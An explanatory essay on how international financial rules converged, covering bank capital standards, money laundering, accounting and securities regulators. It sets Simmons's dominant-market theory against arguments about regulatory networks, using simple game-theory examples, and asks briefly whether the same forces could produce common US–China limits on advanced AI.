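# Dominant Markets and International Regulatory Harmonization: Financial Standards and Limits on Advanced AI

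## What regulatory harmonization is and why it needs explaining

Regulatory harmonization is the process by which different countries' rules on the same matter become alike. Financial rules have harmonized considerably since the 1980s. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as lawful income, as a crime in itself. By 2024 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes the international standards on money laundering, counted more than 200 jurisdictions committed to them. Bank rules also converged. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, cites a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. By 1994 all 129 countries in the survey required their banks to hold some minimum of capital, and 92 percent reported calculating it in much the same way. Simmons acknowledges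 that the figures may be exaggerated because countries reported on themselves, but even exaggerated answers suggest that countries wanted their rules to look alike.

Nobody had the power to order this. Finance, as Simmons points out, has no equivalent of the World Trade Organization to settle disputes between governments, and binding financial treaties are rare outside Europe. The rules on bank capital and several other matters also became stricter, although theory predicted the opposite. Owners of money that can cross borders can take it out of a country whose rules cost them too much, so governments competing for financial business should have undercut one another. Economists call this a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes rules below the level that would serve countries best, though not necessarily to the laxest level found anywhere.

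*The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Verdier, 2013) traces the lack of an international financial regulator to the Bretton Woods agreements of 1944, in which the Allies designed the postwar monetary system. The planners fixed exchange rates and expected governments to keep most private capital at home. They therefore created the International Monetary Fund to oversee currencies, hoped for a trade organization, and made no provision for regulating international private finance. The fixed rates collapsed between 1971 and 1973, and nearly all the industrialized countries gave up their capital controls over the 1970s and 1980s. The foreign assets of banks in the countries that report to the Bank for International Settlements grew from $687 billion in 1977 to $30.1 trillion in 2010. National regulators had to deal with international finance well before there was an institution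 for it, so they improvised.

### What a bank capital rule requires

A bank's capital is, roughly, the funding that comes from its owners and that it does not have to pay back. Losses fall on the owners first, so the more capital a bank has, the more it can lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything.

A capital ratio divides capital by assets, and in the version that most countries adopted, risky assets count for more than safe ones. Take a bank with three assets of 100 each: government bonds, home mortgages and loans to companies. Suppose the regulator assigns them risk weights of 0, 50 and 100 percent. Then:

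- Weighted assets = (0 × 100) + (0.5 × 100) + (1 × 100) = 150
- Capital required under an 8 percent rule = 0.08 × 150 = 12

The owners must supply at least 12 of the 300, and the bank may borrow the other 288. If it sells the bonds and lends the proceeds to companies, its assets still total 300, but the weighted total rises to 250 and the capital requirement to 20.

The same arithmetic gives banks a reason to resist. Suppose this bank earns 1.8 a year, a 15 percent return on its capital of 12. In a country whose regulator let it operate with 6, the return would be close to 30 percent, less the interest on the extra 6 it would have to borrow. It could also charge less for its loans than a rival under the stricter rule. These advantages explain the prediction of a race to the bottom and the worry about competitiveness during the making of the 1988 Basel Accord, which set the 8 percent minimum.

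### The bodies that write the standards

Four international bodies matter most here, and none of them can compel a country to do anything.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has 45 members, all central banks and bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a guide by Poland's financial regulator, KNF. Under its *Charter*, the committee decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to writing its standards into their own countries' rules, and banks have to follow the standards only once members have done so.

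Regulators of stock and bond markets meet in the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Its members oversee more than 95 percent of the world's securities markets, in more than 130 jurisdictions, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report*. IOSCO promotes adherence to its standards, but only the national commissions have the authority to enforce them.

FATF is a more political body. Government ministers founded it in 1989, and officials from its members, including the United States and China, set its recommendations by consensus. Members promise to carry out the recommendations and to let other members review their compliance. FATF's *Mandate* (2019) nonetheless states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations.

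The International Accounting Standards Board, a panel of experts inside a private non-profit called the IFRS Foundation, writes accounting standards. The foundation's trustees answer to a monitoring board of public authorities. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), more than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply the standards, and the foundation is cutting the panel from 14 members to 10. The panel cannot legislate, so its standards bind a company only where a legislature or regulator has adopted them, as the European Union did by a regulation of 2002.

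Scholars describe the Basel Committee and IOSCO as regulatory networks, meaning informal bodies in which national regulators, rather than foreign ministries, agree on non-binding standards. FATF and the accounting board fit the term less well, though writers on the subject often discuss all four together.

These bodies have had uneven success. Verdier observes that for years regulators had detailed rules on bank capital but made negligible progress on hedge funds and credit rating agencies, and that they never settled how countries should divide the work, or the losses, when an international bank fails. Edoardo Martino, Hossein Nabilou and Alessio Pacces, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in April 2025, likewise found remarkable harmonization only in some areas of finance. The theory that globalization simply makes rules converge is therefore inadequate, because it doesn't explain why bank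 capital rules converged and rules for failed banks did not.

### Pressure and persuasion

The fact that countries have similar rules is weak evidence of how the rules became similar. Simmons compares this to two firms charging the same price, which may have colluded or competed. Several forces could have made financial rules converge, and they have different implications for whether the same could happen elsewhere.

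The problem often starts with a negative externality, meaning harm that one jurisdiction's rules or conduct impose on another. If one country's lax rules let a bank operate with too little capital and the bank fails, banks in another country may not get back the money it owes them. In 1974, for example, the collapse of Bankhaus Herstatt in Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States disrupted lending between banks. In response, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee.

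A country that suffers such harm may try to change the other's rule through political pressure, which means threats, blacklists, sanctions or loss of access used by governments. FATF publishes a list of countries whose defences against money laundering it considers deficient. FATF's June *grey list* (2026) added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, which had each agreed to a plan of reforms.

Market pressure comes from customers, investors and trading partners, and it can work without any government acting. In a 1995 speech that Simmons quotes, Bernard Fraser, then governor of Australia's central bank, said that once the large countries had adopted capital requirements, others had to follow or see their banks "perceived as somewhat inferior institutions".

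Network persuasion is a change in a regulator's policy caused by argument, learning or professional norms among its foreign counterparts. For example, a supervisor might hear from colleagues abroad how a new inspection method caught a failing bank early, and adopt it at home because she believes it works. George Blunden, the Basel Committee's first chairman, said the committee's purpose was for supervisors "to learn from each other", not to make any far-fetched attempt to harmonize national systems. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, imagined a world order made of such contacts between officials.

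These forces are hard to tell apart because people on different sides cite the same cases. Simmons credits the spread of bank capital rules mainly to market pressure, as part of a wider argument that the dominant financial centres made the decisions and the rest of the world adjusted. A defender of networks, in Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), lists bank capital among their achievements. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), a study of banking regulation in poorer countries, finds both forces. Regulators and large banks there seek a better reputation with foreign investors, and they also take up ideas from international policy circles. One way to separate the two forces is to look at countries whose banks do little business abroad, where market pressure should have much less effect but persuasion could still change the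 rules.

### Three games

How much any of these forces has to do depends on what each government stands to gain or lose. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a compact way to show these gains and losses. In the tables below, government A chooses a row and government B chooses a column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

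In a coordination game, both governments want to share a rule but disagree on which one. Accounting comes close to this. When Daimler-Benz prepared to list its shares in New York and restated its 1993 accounts under American rules, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Investors who have to compare companies would be better off with one set of rules. But each government would prefer its own, because switching has an adjustment cost, which is what a country and its firms lose by moving from their present rule to a common one.

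| Coordination | B uses rule X | B uses rule Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses rule X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses rule Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The governments may argue for years over whether to choose X or Y. Once both have settled on X, however, leaving would cut B's payoff from 1 to 0, so nobody needs to police the agreement. As Verdier notes, the usual theory of international institutions predicts that states facing this kind of problem will not pay for monitoring and enforcement.

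The prisoner's dilemma is less forgiving. To defect is to refuse or break a common rule because doing so pays while others keep it.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the rule | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by keeping it. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by keeping it. So A defects whatever it expects B to do, B does the same, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. The race to the bottom is this game with many players. Bank secrecy can be worse still, because the reward for defecting grows as others comply. Simmons argues that the fewer places are willing to take money without questions, the better the terms each of them can get. Promises do not help here, but a penalty larger than 1 for each defection would make keeping the rule the better choice in both columns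 of the table. Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time may also keep the rule for fear that breaking it will end the other side's cooperation.

In an assurance game, each government keeps the rule if it is sure the other will. Two regulators might both prefer sound banks everywhere to any business they could win with lax rules, and still loosen their rules if each expected the other to undercut it.

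| Assurance | B keeps the rule | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma with the 3s and 4s exchanged. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep the rule. Keeping it then gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Defecting gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping the rule is better for A whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections, published data or anything else that raises A's confidence in B can be enough to sustain the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma the corresponding averages are 1 + 2*p* and 2 + 2*p*, so defecting is better by exactly 1 however much A trusts B.

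Outside observers can easily confuse a government that defects out of distrust with one that defects because it gains by doing so. Both behave the same way, and neither has much reason to admit its motive. Arguments about whether a common rule is possible are often about which of these payoff tables describes the governments' incentives.

All three tables also treat the players as equals, which Simmons thinks does not suit finance. In 2000 the American stock market made up nearly half the value of all the world's stock markets. A dominant market here means a jurisdiction whose market is so large that it can set its own rules whatever others do, and whose rules change the choices of everyone else. Other jurisdictions are followers, which must decide how to respond.

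Did financial rules converge because of the influence of the dominant markets, or because regulators persuaded one another? And do the same forces act on the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI models? No world authority can impose limits on advanced AI, just as none could impose capital rules on banks. For the two countries to adopt common limits, each will need its own reasons to want them and to keep to them when defecting looks profitable.

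## The argument that dominant markets set the rules and others choose to follow

Simmons, a political scientist, argues that American and British regulators changed their rules in their own interest, and that this altered other countries' choices so much that any later negotiations were "merely splitting hairs". Some countries copied the new rules because it benefited them, while others did so only under pressure from the United States. She tries to predict which response a given rule will produce, and what kind of international institution, if any, will emerge.

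### How dominant the two markets were

Simmons collects several figures on the position of the United States and the United Kingdom in world finance. The United States had nearly half of the world's stock market value in 2000. About 85 percent of the world's currency trades involved the dollar. Pension funds and other institutional investors held assets worth 170 percent of national income in the United States and 162 percent in the United Kingdom, compared with 77 percent in Japan and 46 percent in Germany. London alone had more than 550 international banks. Together the two countries exported about $12.6 billion of financial services a year in the 1990s, slightly less than the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. Britons and Americans had chaired the Basel Committee for 19 of its first 27 years, and no German, Swiss, French or Japanese central banker had chaired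 it.

A committee chair has some influence over the agenda, but the dollar's share gives the United States much more leverage. A foreign bank that deals in dollars usually needs access to American payment systems, and the American government can threaten to cut it off. The size of the stock market also gives the United States leverage, because foreign companies want to raise money in New York and have to meet American rules to do so.

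Simmons sometimes writes of one dominant centre and sometimes of two. The inconsistency matters little as long as Washington and London want the same thing, as they mostly did in her cases. Her argument does not cover what happens when regulators in two large markets want different rules.

### From a domestic rule to a foreign response

The argument begins with a regulator in the dominant market who changes a rule for domestic reasons, such as bank failures or a fraud that has cost investors money and angered the legislature. Simmons takes this first change as given and asks what follows from it.

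Her second step is that the dominant market will not withdraw the rule just because other countries decline to follow. She calls the United States hegemonic in finance because it would lose more by giving up its preferred rule than by trying to change the rest of the world's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stricter rule saves the United States 20 in avoided bank failures and drives 5 worth of business abroad. The United States gains 15 even if nobody copies the rule. A small financial centre might gain only 2 from the same rule and lose the same 5, so it would be 3 worse off if it went first. The rest of the argument depends on the dominant market gaining from the rule even if no other country adopts it.

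The new rule then changes what foreign firms can earn, which determines how their governments respond. If customers come to see places without the rule as risky or expensive to deal with, a government that wants to keep its financial business has a reason to copy the rule. It has another reason if its firms need the rule at home to enter the dominant market.

Sometimes a dominant market's rule makes it profitable for other countries to do the opposite. Simmons gives two examples. Economic sanctions raise the returns to anyone who keeps trading with the target. Similarly, if American regulators have not approved a medicine that Mexico's authorities have judged safe and effective, its absence from American pharmacies gives Mexico even more reason to allow its sale. A rule may also have little effect on foreign profits, and then the theory gives no basis for predicting what foreign governments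 will do.

The dominant market needs a foreign policy only after it has set its own rule. Its regulators then consider whether they would be harmed if other countries did not copy the rule. If they would not be harmed, they have no reason to care whether anyone copies it. If they would be harmed but other countries want to copy the rule anyway, the regulators can limit themselves to explaining it and helping to train foreign supervisors. They have reason to use political pressure when the harm is large and the other countries gain by resisting.

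Simmons therefore classifies rules by how strong an incentive followers have to emulate them and how large a negative externality the dominant market suffers if they don't. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations, and she illustrates each combination with one area of finance.

| Incentive to emulate | Harm to the dominant market | How harmonization should happen | Role of an international institution | Simmons's example |
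|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Large | Market pressure, with help from the dominant market | Wide membership; spreads information and gives technical help | Bank capital |
| Weak | Large | Political pressure from the dominant market | Monitors countries and punishes those that refuse, unless the harm has a few fixed sources | Money laundering |
| Strong | Small | Market pressure, country by country | Little; may lend an international appearance to the dominant market's own rule | Accounting rules for companies selling shares to the public |
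| Weak | Small | Probably not at all; through politics if it does | Minimal | Sharing information between securities regulators to prosecute fraud |

The table implies that, under Simmons's theory, an international institution with real powers of enforcement suggests that many of the countries it deals with did not want the rule. The dominant market has little reason to set up inspections and punishments when other countries would adopt the rule anyway.

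### What a follower gains and loses

A made-up example shows how the two facts work together. Suppose a small country must decide whether to match a stricter bank capital rule in the dominant market, and matching it counts as 0. Keeping a laxer rule saves the country's banks 3, since they can operate with less capital. But the laxer rule also hurts their reputation, so foreign banks charge them more to borrow, which costs them 5 and leaves them 2 worse off than if the country had matched the rule.

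- Keep the laxer rule: 3 − 5 = −2
- Copy the stricter rule: 0

The country copies, and nobody has to threaten it. Its incentive to emulate is 2.

Now suppose the rule requires banks to report suspicious deposits, and the country earns 5 from foreigners who bank there because its banks don't ask about their deposits. Lax rules will not lower these customers' opinion of the country.

- Keep the laxer rule: 5 − 0 = 5
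- Copy the stricter rule: 0

Here the incentive to emulate is −5, and the country will copy only if it expects a penalty above 5 for refusing.

Simmons reasons that the dominant market should be willing to spend up to the value of the harm it is importing to end that harm. For example, if secret accounts abroad do 8 units of harm in the United States, any policy that ends them for less than 8 units is worth imposing.

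However, a large penalty need not cost much to impose. Barring the country's banks from the American market might cost the country 6 and American banks only 1. The threat would then be worth making even if the secret accounts cost the United States only 4. If it worked, the country would lose 5 and the United States would gain 4, a combined loss of 1. A dominant market can therefore gain by pushing for a common rule that does more harm than good overall, because other countries bear most of the harm.

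### Bilateral deals and multilateral enforcement

The calculation becomes harder for the dominant market when there are several such countries. Suppose four of them earn 5 each from secret banking. The United States persuades three to stop, and all their customers move to the fourth. That country now earns 20 and will stop only if the penalty is above 20. The harm in the United States has not fallen, because the money has only moved to another country.

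Even if all four give in together, each knows it could collect the whole 20 by secretly returning to its old practices while the others comply. So the United States needs a way to find out who is cheating, and the cheats have a strong incentive to lie. It also needs other rich countries to join in the punishment, although each would rather leave the punishing to others.

Under these conditions, Simmons expects a multilateral body with powers of surveillance and sanction. Inspectors who apply the same tests everywhere provide information that a government's own report cannot, and an agreed list of penalties makes it harder for the punishing countries to leave enforcement to one another. She expects broad membership because the harm can come from almost anywhere, though the organizers may leave out a country they see no way of holding to the rules.

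Where harm comes from a few known places and cannot easily move, a bilateral deal takes less negotiation than a multilateral one, and each side can enforce it by refusing to cooperate with a partner that cheats. Simmons puts requests for evidence in securities fraud cases in this category, since American regulators mainly need clear understandings with a few important counterparts abroad. Bilateral deals may also multiply without anyone planning it. Simmons cites political scientist Kenneth Oye's point that a deal that diverts harm away from one country tends to push it onto the countries left out, which then have a stronger reason to seek deals of their own.

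The choice between bilateral action and an institution therefore depends on how easily the harm could reappear elsewhere, as well as on how large it is. An offshore centre that did great damage could, in principle, be dealt with bilaterally if no other centre could replace it, while a smaller harm that could reappear in fifty places might justify an institution.

### How a follower can lose from a rule it chose to copy

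Simmons does not expect the dominant market to join a race to the bottom. She argues that it would be odd for a market as large and competitive as the American one to give up a rule it wanted just to win back a little business from a small rival. The dominant market can prevent a general decline in standards. Smaller centres may still undercut one another, which is consistent with her argument.

A dominant market has reason to keep a strict rule only while the benefits exceed the business it loses. In the earlier example, the United States gained 20 from its rule and lost 5 in business. If the business at risk rose to 25, because banking had become easier to move or a foreign market had grown large enough to receive it, American regulators would face the same temptation as other regulators to choose a laxer rule.

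Simmons disagrees more sharply with theories of mutual gain. In the 1980s Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, argued that governments create international institutions to reduce uncertainty and make agreements easier to reach, so that all members gain from cooperating. Simmons doubts that this can explain finance. Enormous and volatile flows of money ought to create plenty of uncertainty for institutions to reduce, yet governments built much stronger institutions for trade.

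She also denies that everybody gains. Before the dominant market acted, the country that copied the capital rule had a score of 3, because its banks saved 3 by holding less capital and nobody thought worse of them for it. Afterwards, it could score 0 by copying the rule or −2 by refusing. It chose 0 without pressure from any government and ended up 3 worse off than before the rule existed.

The country might still come out ahead if its citizens gained more than 3 from sounder banks. But its decision to copy doesn't show whether they did, because that decision depended only on 0 being better than −2. The fact that a government freely adopted a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule was good for the country.

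Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, generalized the point as "go-it-alone power". Some governments can proceed with a new arrangement whether or not others take part, and once they do, the others can no longer keep the old situation. A government may then join voluntarily even though it expects to be worse off than before the arrangement. In *Ruling the world* (2000), Gruber argues that the losers stay in because the winners would go on benefiting without them.

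Gruber's main cases come from outside financial regulation. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2004) uses Europe's monetary arrangements, whose architects could make it impossible for their neighbours to carry on as before, and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada already had a free trade agreement from 1989, so Mexico no longer had the option of all three countries trading on the old terms. Gruber's *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* traces much of developing countries' enthusiasm for free trade to this kind of defensive wish not to be left behind by their neighbours.

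*Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) summarizes a similar idea from Richards's work on aviation, the "reversion point", meaning the rules that will apply if negotiations fail. A government that can set the reversion point shapes the bargain before negotiations begin. After the Second World War, aircraft had to land often to refuel, and many of the landing sites belonged to the British Empire, which gave British negotiators an edge over the Americans. Better aircraft made those sites less valuable, and the advantage passed to the United States, which had by far the larger share of the commercial market.

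In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions even when considerations of power would seem to weigh against it. He does not accept Gruber's explanation of why such institutions have become stronger and more numerous. One can accept both judgments, because a theory of why the last country joins an institution does not necessarily explain why the first ones wanted to build it.

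Go-it-alone power also depends on the leading countries gaining even if others do not follow, which limits how far it applies to regulation. The United States could benefit from sounder American banks even if some foreign banks stayed weak. A law against money laundering does much less good if the money can move to a country that does not check where it came from. Countries that refuse to follow can then keep their old rules, which have become more profitable for them. Gruber's mechanism thus fits the half of Simmons's table where followers have a strong incentive to emulate, while in the other half the dominant market has to use threats.

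### How much four cases can show

Simmons says she picked her four cases to illustrate the four combinations of incentive and harm. A sceptic can object that anyone who knows how a case ended can easily describe the incentives to fit. The best reply is that she selected on the supposed causes and covered every combination, including one where she expected little to happen, which is better than collecting successful agreements and looking for what they share. She also reports where the theory does badly. It led her to expect little harmonization in information sharing between securities regulators, but they had signed many bilateral agreements. She calls this the most uncomfortable fit and concedes that she probably underestimated the harm to the United States.

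Getting three cases out of four right is a modest result. Tossing a coin in each case to choose between market and political pressure would get at least three right about 31 percent of the time (5 chances in 16). Simmons deserves more credit than this suggests because she also predicted what kind of institution would appear, and a coin would rarely get both right. But Simmons herself chose the cases, classified them and judged the results. Events after 2001 are a fairer test because she could not have fitted the theory to them.

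Another weakness of the design is that the United States and Britain are the dominant centres in all four cases, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without a dominant centre. It also cannot separate the size of their markets from the skill of their regulators, although Simmons mentions both. Bach and Newman make the same criticism of the whole literature on market size. They argue that a large market gives a country only potential influence, and that using it takes regulatory capacity, meaning the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules at home. Their evidence includes the regulation of personal data, where the European Union and the United States took opposite approaches and the Europeans were far more successful in exporting theirs. Both markets were very large, so size alone does not explain the difference.

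Simmons can accept most of this amendment. She already counts regulatory expertise among the sources of American and British dominance, and notes that the Federal Reserve collected and analysed market data faster than other central banks. The amendment still matters when applying her theory elsewhere, because a government with a huge market but no competent regulator for the matter in question might not be dominant in her sense.

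Her assumption that the dominant market acts regardless of others also fits some cases better than others. By her own account, American officials worried at first that stricter capital rules would handicap their banks against foreign rivals, which one would not expect if they were going to act regardless. In her defence, a regulator can worry about foreign competition, and work hard to reduce it, without being prepared to abandon the rule. It is hard to know whether the Americans would have kept their rules if every other country had refused to follow, because that did not happen.

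The other half of the theory is the incentive to emulate, which Simmons assesses by looking at profits. The test is whether the dominant market's new rule makes other places costlier or riskier to do business in, which an observer could check before any foreign government has decided what to do. Without a test like this, the only sign that a country had an incentive to copy would be that it copied, and the theory would explain nothing. Banks paying more to borrow after their country declines to adopt a rule would be good evidence of an incentive, while depositors flocking to the country because it declined would be evidence against one.

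That reply works better for firms than for governments. Suppose that, in the invented example, one large international bank gets 1 of the 3 that the follower's banks save under lax rules, and local lenders that never deal with foreigners get the other 2. The international bank also bears the whole reputational loss of 5. The strict rule would then leave the international bank 4 better off and the local lenders 2 worse off. The country as a whole would gain by copying the rule, but a regulator who answers to politicians close to the local lenders may well refuse.

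In *Capital Rules* (2004), David Singer, another political scientist, treats the regulator as an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others, and asks when a regulator would want to harmonize rules with foreign counterparts. He points out that regulators in rich countries differ starkly on this, with some campaigning for common rules and others resisting them. Simmons says little about these differences among the countries that start the process, because she takes the first move as given. Her theory is compatible with Singer's but incomplete without something like it.

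The hardest problem, which Simmons raises herself, is measuring the harm, such as what the United States would suffer if other countries ignored the Basel standards. Researchers may infer large harm from American pressure and then use that harm to explain the pressure. One way to avoid this circularity is to look for evidence that does not depend on foreign policy. For example, the amount a government makes its own firms spend on a problem suggests how seriously it takes that problem, and Simmons cites an industry estimate that reporting large cash transactions cost American banks up to $136 million a year. The theory also requires only a rough ranking of harms, and most people would agree that a chain of bank failures is worse for the United States than a foreign company's confusing accounts.

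However, regulators can change their view of how serious a harm is even when nothing an economist could measure has changed. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after losses that no single regulator had been in a position to see. No wider crisis followed, but Simmons reports that the collapse did much to persuade securities regulators that sharing information was essential to the safety of the whole system. They began to sign multilateral agreements of a kind they had previously done without. Her theory does not explain how regulators estimate such dangers or whose arguments they listen to.

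## The argument that networks of regulators persuade one another

Scholars of regulatory networks study whom regulators talk to and what those conversations change, questions that Simmons mostly leaves out. The subject dates from 1974, when the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets and chief executives did not closely guide. *The Accountability of Government Networks* (Slaughter 2001) recounts that most theorists lost interest in the 1980s and returned to the subject in the 1990s, partly because of the work of the Basel Committee and other financial regulators. In an early statement of her view, Slaughter (1997) argued that the state was separating into its working parts, such as courts, regulators and legislatures, rather than disappearing, and that each part was forming ties with its counterparts abroad.

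### How contact can change a regulator's policy

In *A New World Order*, Slaughter writes that regulators who regularly deal with each other exchange information, learn whom to trust and start to care about their reputation in the group. In her account, experienced members train newer ones and pass on a view of what a competent regulator does.

The information can be very practical. Joel Klein, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, praised a workshop on international cartels because front-line enforcers could meet there and work on common problems. Slaughter opens her chapter on how a networked world order would function with his remark. A prosecutor at such a workshop might hear how a colleague got one member of a cartel to inform on the others, and try the same at home. She would do so because she expects it to work, not because anyone has threatened her or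 because investors will reward her country.

Reputation gives a regulator a reason to cooperate even when a request is a nuisance. If Italian officials ignore a French request for trading records, the French will remember it when the Italians need something, and may tell others. Market pressure also penalizes a bad reputation, but here other regulators impose the penalty, so it can reach an official whose country has hardly any foreign investors.

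Socialization goes deeper because it changes what a regulator wants. Suppose a new commissioner spends a week every year with people who regard insider trading (dealing in shares on confidential information) as a kind of theft. She may come to share their view and be embarrassed to run an agency that never prosecutes it. *What Makes Networks Effective* (Zaring 2009) connects this to the idea of an epistemic community, a group of experts who think about a problem in the same way. Zaring, a law professor who defends networks, admits that the concept is squishy but thinks it surely plays some part.

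Training matters because a regulator can find a rule convincing and still have nobody on the staff who knows how to apply it.

Slaughter (2004) concludes that networks already make rules more alike, improve compliance with international agreements and help governments cooperate. She thinks networks could create "a genuine global rule of law without centralized global institutions" if governments built them deliberately.

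Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, gave a more restrained account in *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002). In a passage that Zaring quotes, Raustiala wrote that networks seem to make rules converge through "a decentralized, incremental process of interaction and emulation". Regulators with a developed model export it through advice and training, which also give weaker agencies the skills to run it. He expected networks to supplement treaties rather than replace them. An agency that has learned to police its own market can better do what a treaty requires, and countries whose rules are already similar can more easily agree on something more ambitious.

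Part of Raustiala's account does not involve persuasion. Suppose that adopting a common format for evidence requests costs a regulator 10 and saves 1 for every foreign regulator already using it. When five others use the format, a newcomer loses 5 by joining. When twenty use it, the newcomer gains 10. Leaving later makes little sense unless many leave together, which is why Raustiala expected such convergence to be "relatively sticky". A regulator who joins twenty others may have learned nothing from them but still has an incentive to emulate them. This incentive is much like the one Simmons describes, except that it comes from other regulators rather than from banks' customers.

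Critics also worry about how informal these contacts are. Slaughter quotes the legal scholar Philip Alston, who saw them as a move "into the back rooms" that bypassed national politics. If Alston is right, the problem is practical as well as democratic, because a regulator who makes an agreement this way may then need approval from a legislature that took no part in the discussions.

### Verdier's objection

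Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, argues that networks can solve fairly simple coordination problems, where governments' interests already coincide. He expects them to do much worse when the choice of rule decides who gains and who loses, or when a country can benefit from defecting. Regulators work under laws and political constraints at home, and the networks cannot monitor or enforce what their members agree to.

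An offshore centre might lose 5 in business by adopting a strict rule against securities fraud, while American investors would gain 8. If the United States paid the centre 6 to adopt the rule, the centre would end up 1 better off and the United States 2. But securities regulators have no aid budget and cannot offer lower tariffs. Such payments require negotiations across several subjects at once, whereas a network typically handles only one, as Ahdieh (2015) explains in *Coordination and Conflict*, a defence of networks that sets out Verdier's case in some detail. Without the payment, the centre's regulator could still have good reason to refuse the rule after hearing every argument for it.

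Domestic constraints limited cooperation after the collapse of Barings. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulatory agencies agreed to share information about their members' trading. Simmons reports that the Japanese authorities could not sign because Japan's regulatory structure did not allow it. Italy's regulators signed, but its stock exchanges could not join because they had no right to monitor their own members. Officials in both countries may have been completely convinced that sharing information was right. The mechanisms Slaughter describes can persuade officials, but officials often lack the power to change the law.

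In a blog post for other lawyers, Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), Verdier presented the article as a caution against Slaughter's optimism. Zaring replied on Opinio Juris that the networks had a long list of achievements, including mutual recognition in drug regulation and accounting standards as well as bank capital. He summed up Verdier's view as being that networks are "basically ignorable" because they cannot make their members do anything unpalatable. In Opinio Juris' *Response to D. Zaring* (2009), Verdier defended his choice of cases, saying he had picked networks in banking, securities and antitrust that other scholars considered successful to make the test hard for his theory. He had left out networks that help carry out European directives, and expert bodies whose members are mostly not national regulators.

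Zaring and Verdier disagree partly because Verdier excluded expert bodies. The accounting standards on Zaring's list come from a private panel of experts, not from the kind of network Verdier was criticizing. On bank capital, they judge success differently. Zaring is impressed by how many countries comply with the Basel rules, while Verdier blames the first accord's shortcomings on the committee's inability to enforce it. Choosing three admired networks was a sensible way for Verdier to test the optimists' claims, but the networks' weaknesses do not show that their members never persuaded one another.

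Zaring's own research partly supports the other side. He compared five networks to which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of stock markets, belonged. IOSCO relied on familiarity and positive incentives, and the SEC had failed to get accounting standards from it. The International Accounting Standards Board then produced standards that it became a disadvantage to ignore. Zaring concluded that networks are most likely to succeed when members benefit from belonging and also suffer for leaving or failing to comply. The prospect of suffering would work just as well on a regulator who had not been persuaded, so his explanation of success is closer to Simmons's theory than to Slaughter's.

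The role of persuasion may also depend on who belongs to a network. *Introduction to Symposium on Stavros Gadinis, Three Pathways to Global Standards* summarizes Gadinis's argument that private networks respond to markets, regulators' networks rely on expertise, and networks of ministries follow their governments' political concerns. If he is right, persuasion should matter more in the Basel Committee and IOSCO than in FATF, which government ministers founded.

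### Can networks help when interests conflict?

Academic enthusiasm for networks faded. Ahdieh found that references to them in law journals peaked in 2010 and then declined steadily. He attributes this partly to the financial crisis of 2008, which the networks did little to prevent or resolve, even though financial regulation was supposed to be where they worked best.

Ahdieh nevertheless rejects the view that networks are useless whenever governments disagree. He draws on Thomas Schelling, a pioneer of game theory, who pointed out that players can have conflicting preferences and still need to coordinate. In the coordination game described earlier, government A prefers rule X and government B prefers rule Y, but both get nothing if they choose differently. If each tossed a coin, each would average 0.75:

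- A's average = (2 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75
- B's average = (1 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.75

If officials in a network settle on X, A gets 2 and B gets 1. B would have preferred Y but still does better than it would by guessing. The network also does not need the power to enforce the choice.

Ahdieh's argument is a good reply to the claim that all conflict defeats networks. It is much weaker when an offshore centre would do best as the only place without the rule. Ahdieh includes disputes between developed markets and offshore centres among those in which networks might help. But the coordination game is solvable because the parties all want some common rule, and such a centre does not share that interest.

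### Why governments might prefer weak networks

In 2013 Verdier extended his criticism to international financial regulation as a whole. He identified five things governments could gain by cooperating and judged the results.

| Objective | Verdier's assessment |
|---|---|
| Helping one another with basic supervision and enforcement across borders | Largely successful |
| Removing some barriers to international finance by harmonizing rules, such as those on disclosure and accounting | Largely successful |
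| Raising standards where powerful domestic groups resist, as in offshore centres and some countries pressed to reform after the Asian financial crisis | Numerous setbacks |
| Getting the major jurisdictions to adopt stricter rules on the soundness of banks, and to keep to them | Little durable success |
| Settling matters in which acting alone is counterproductive, such as the failure of an international bank | Largely unsuccessful |

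Cooperation succeeded where most governments wanted it and faltered where someone had to give something up, which is roughly what his earlier theory would predict.

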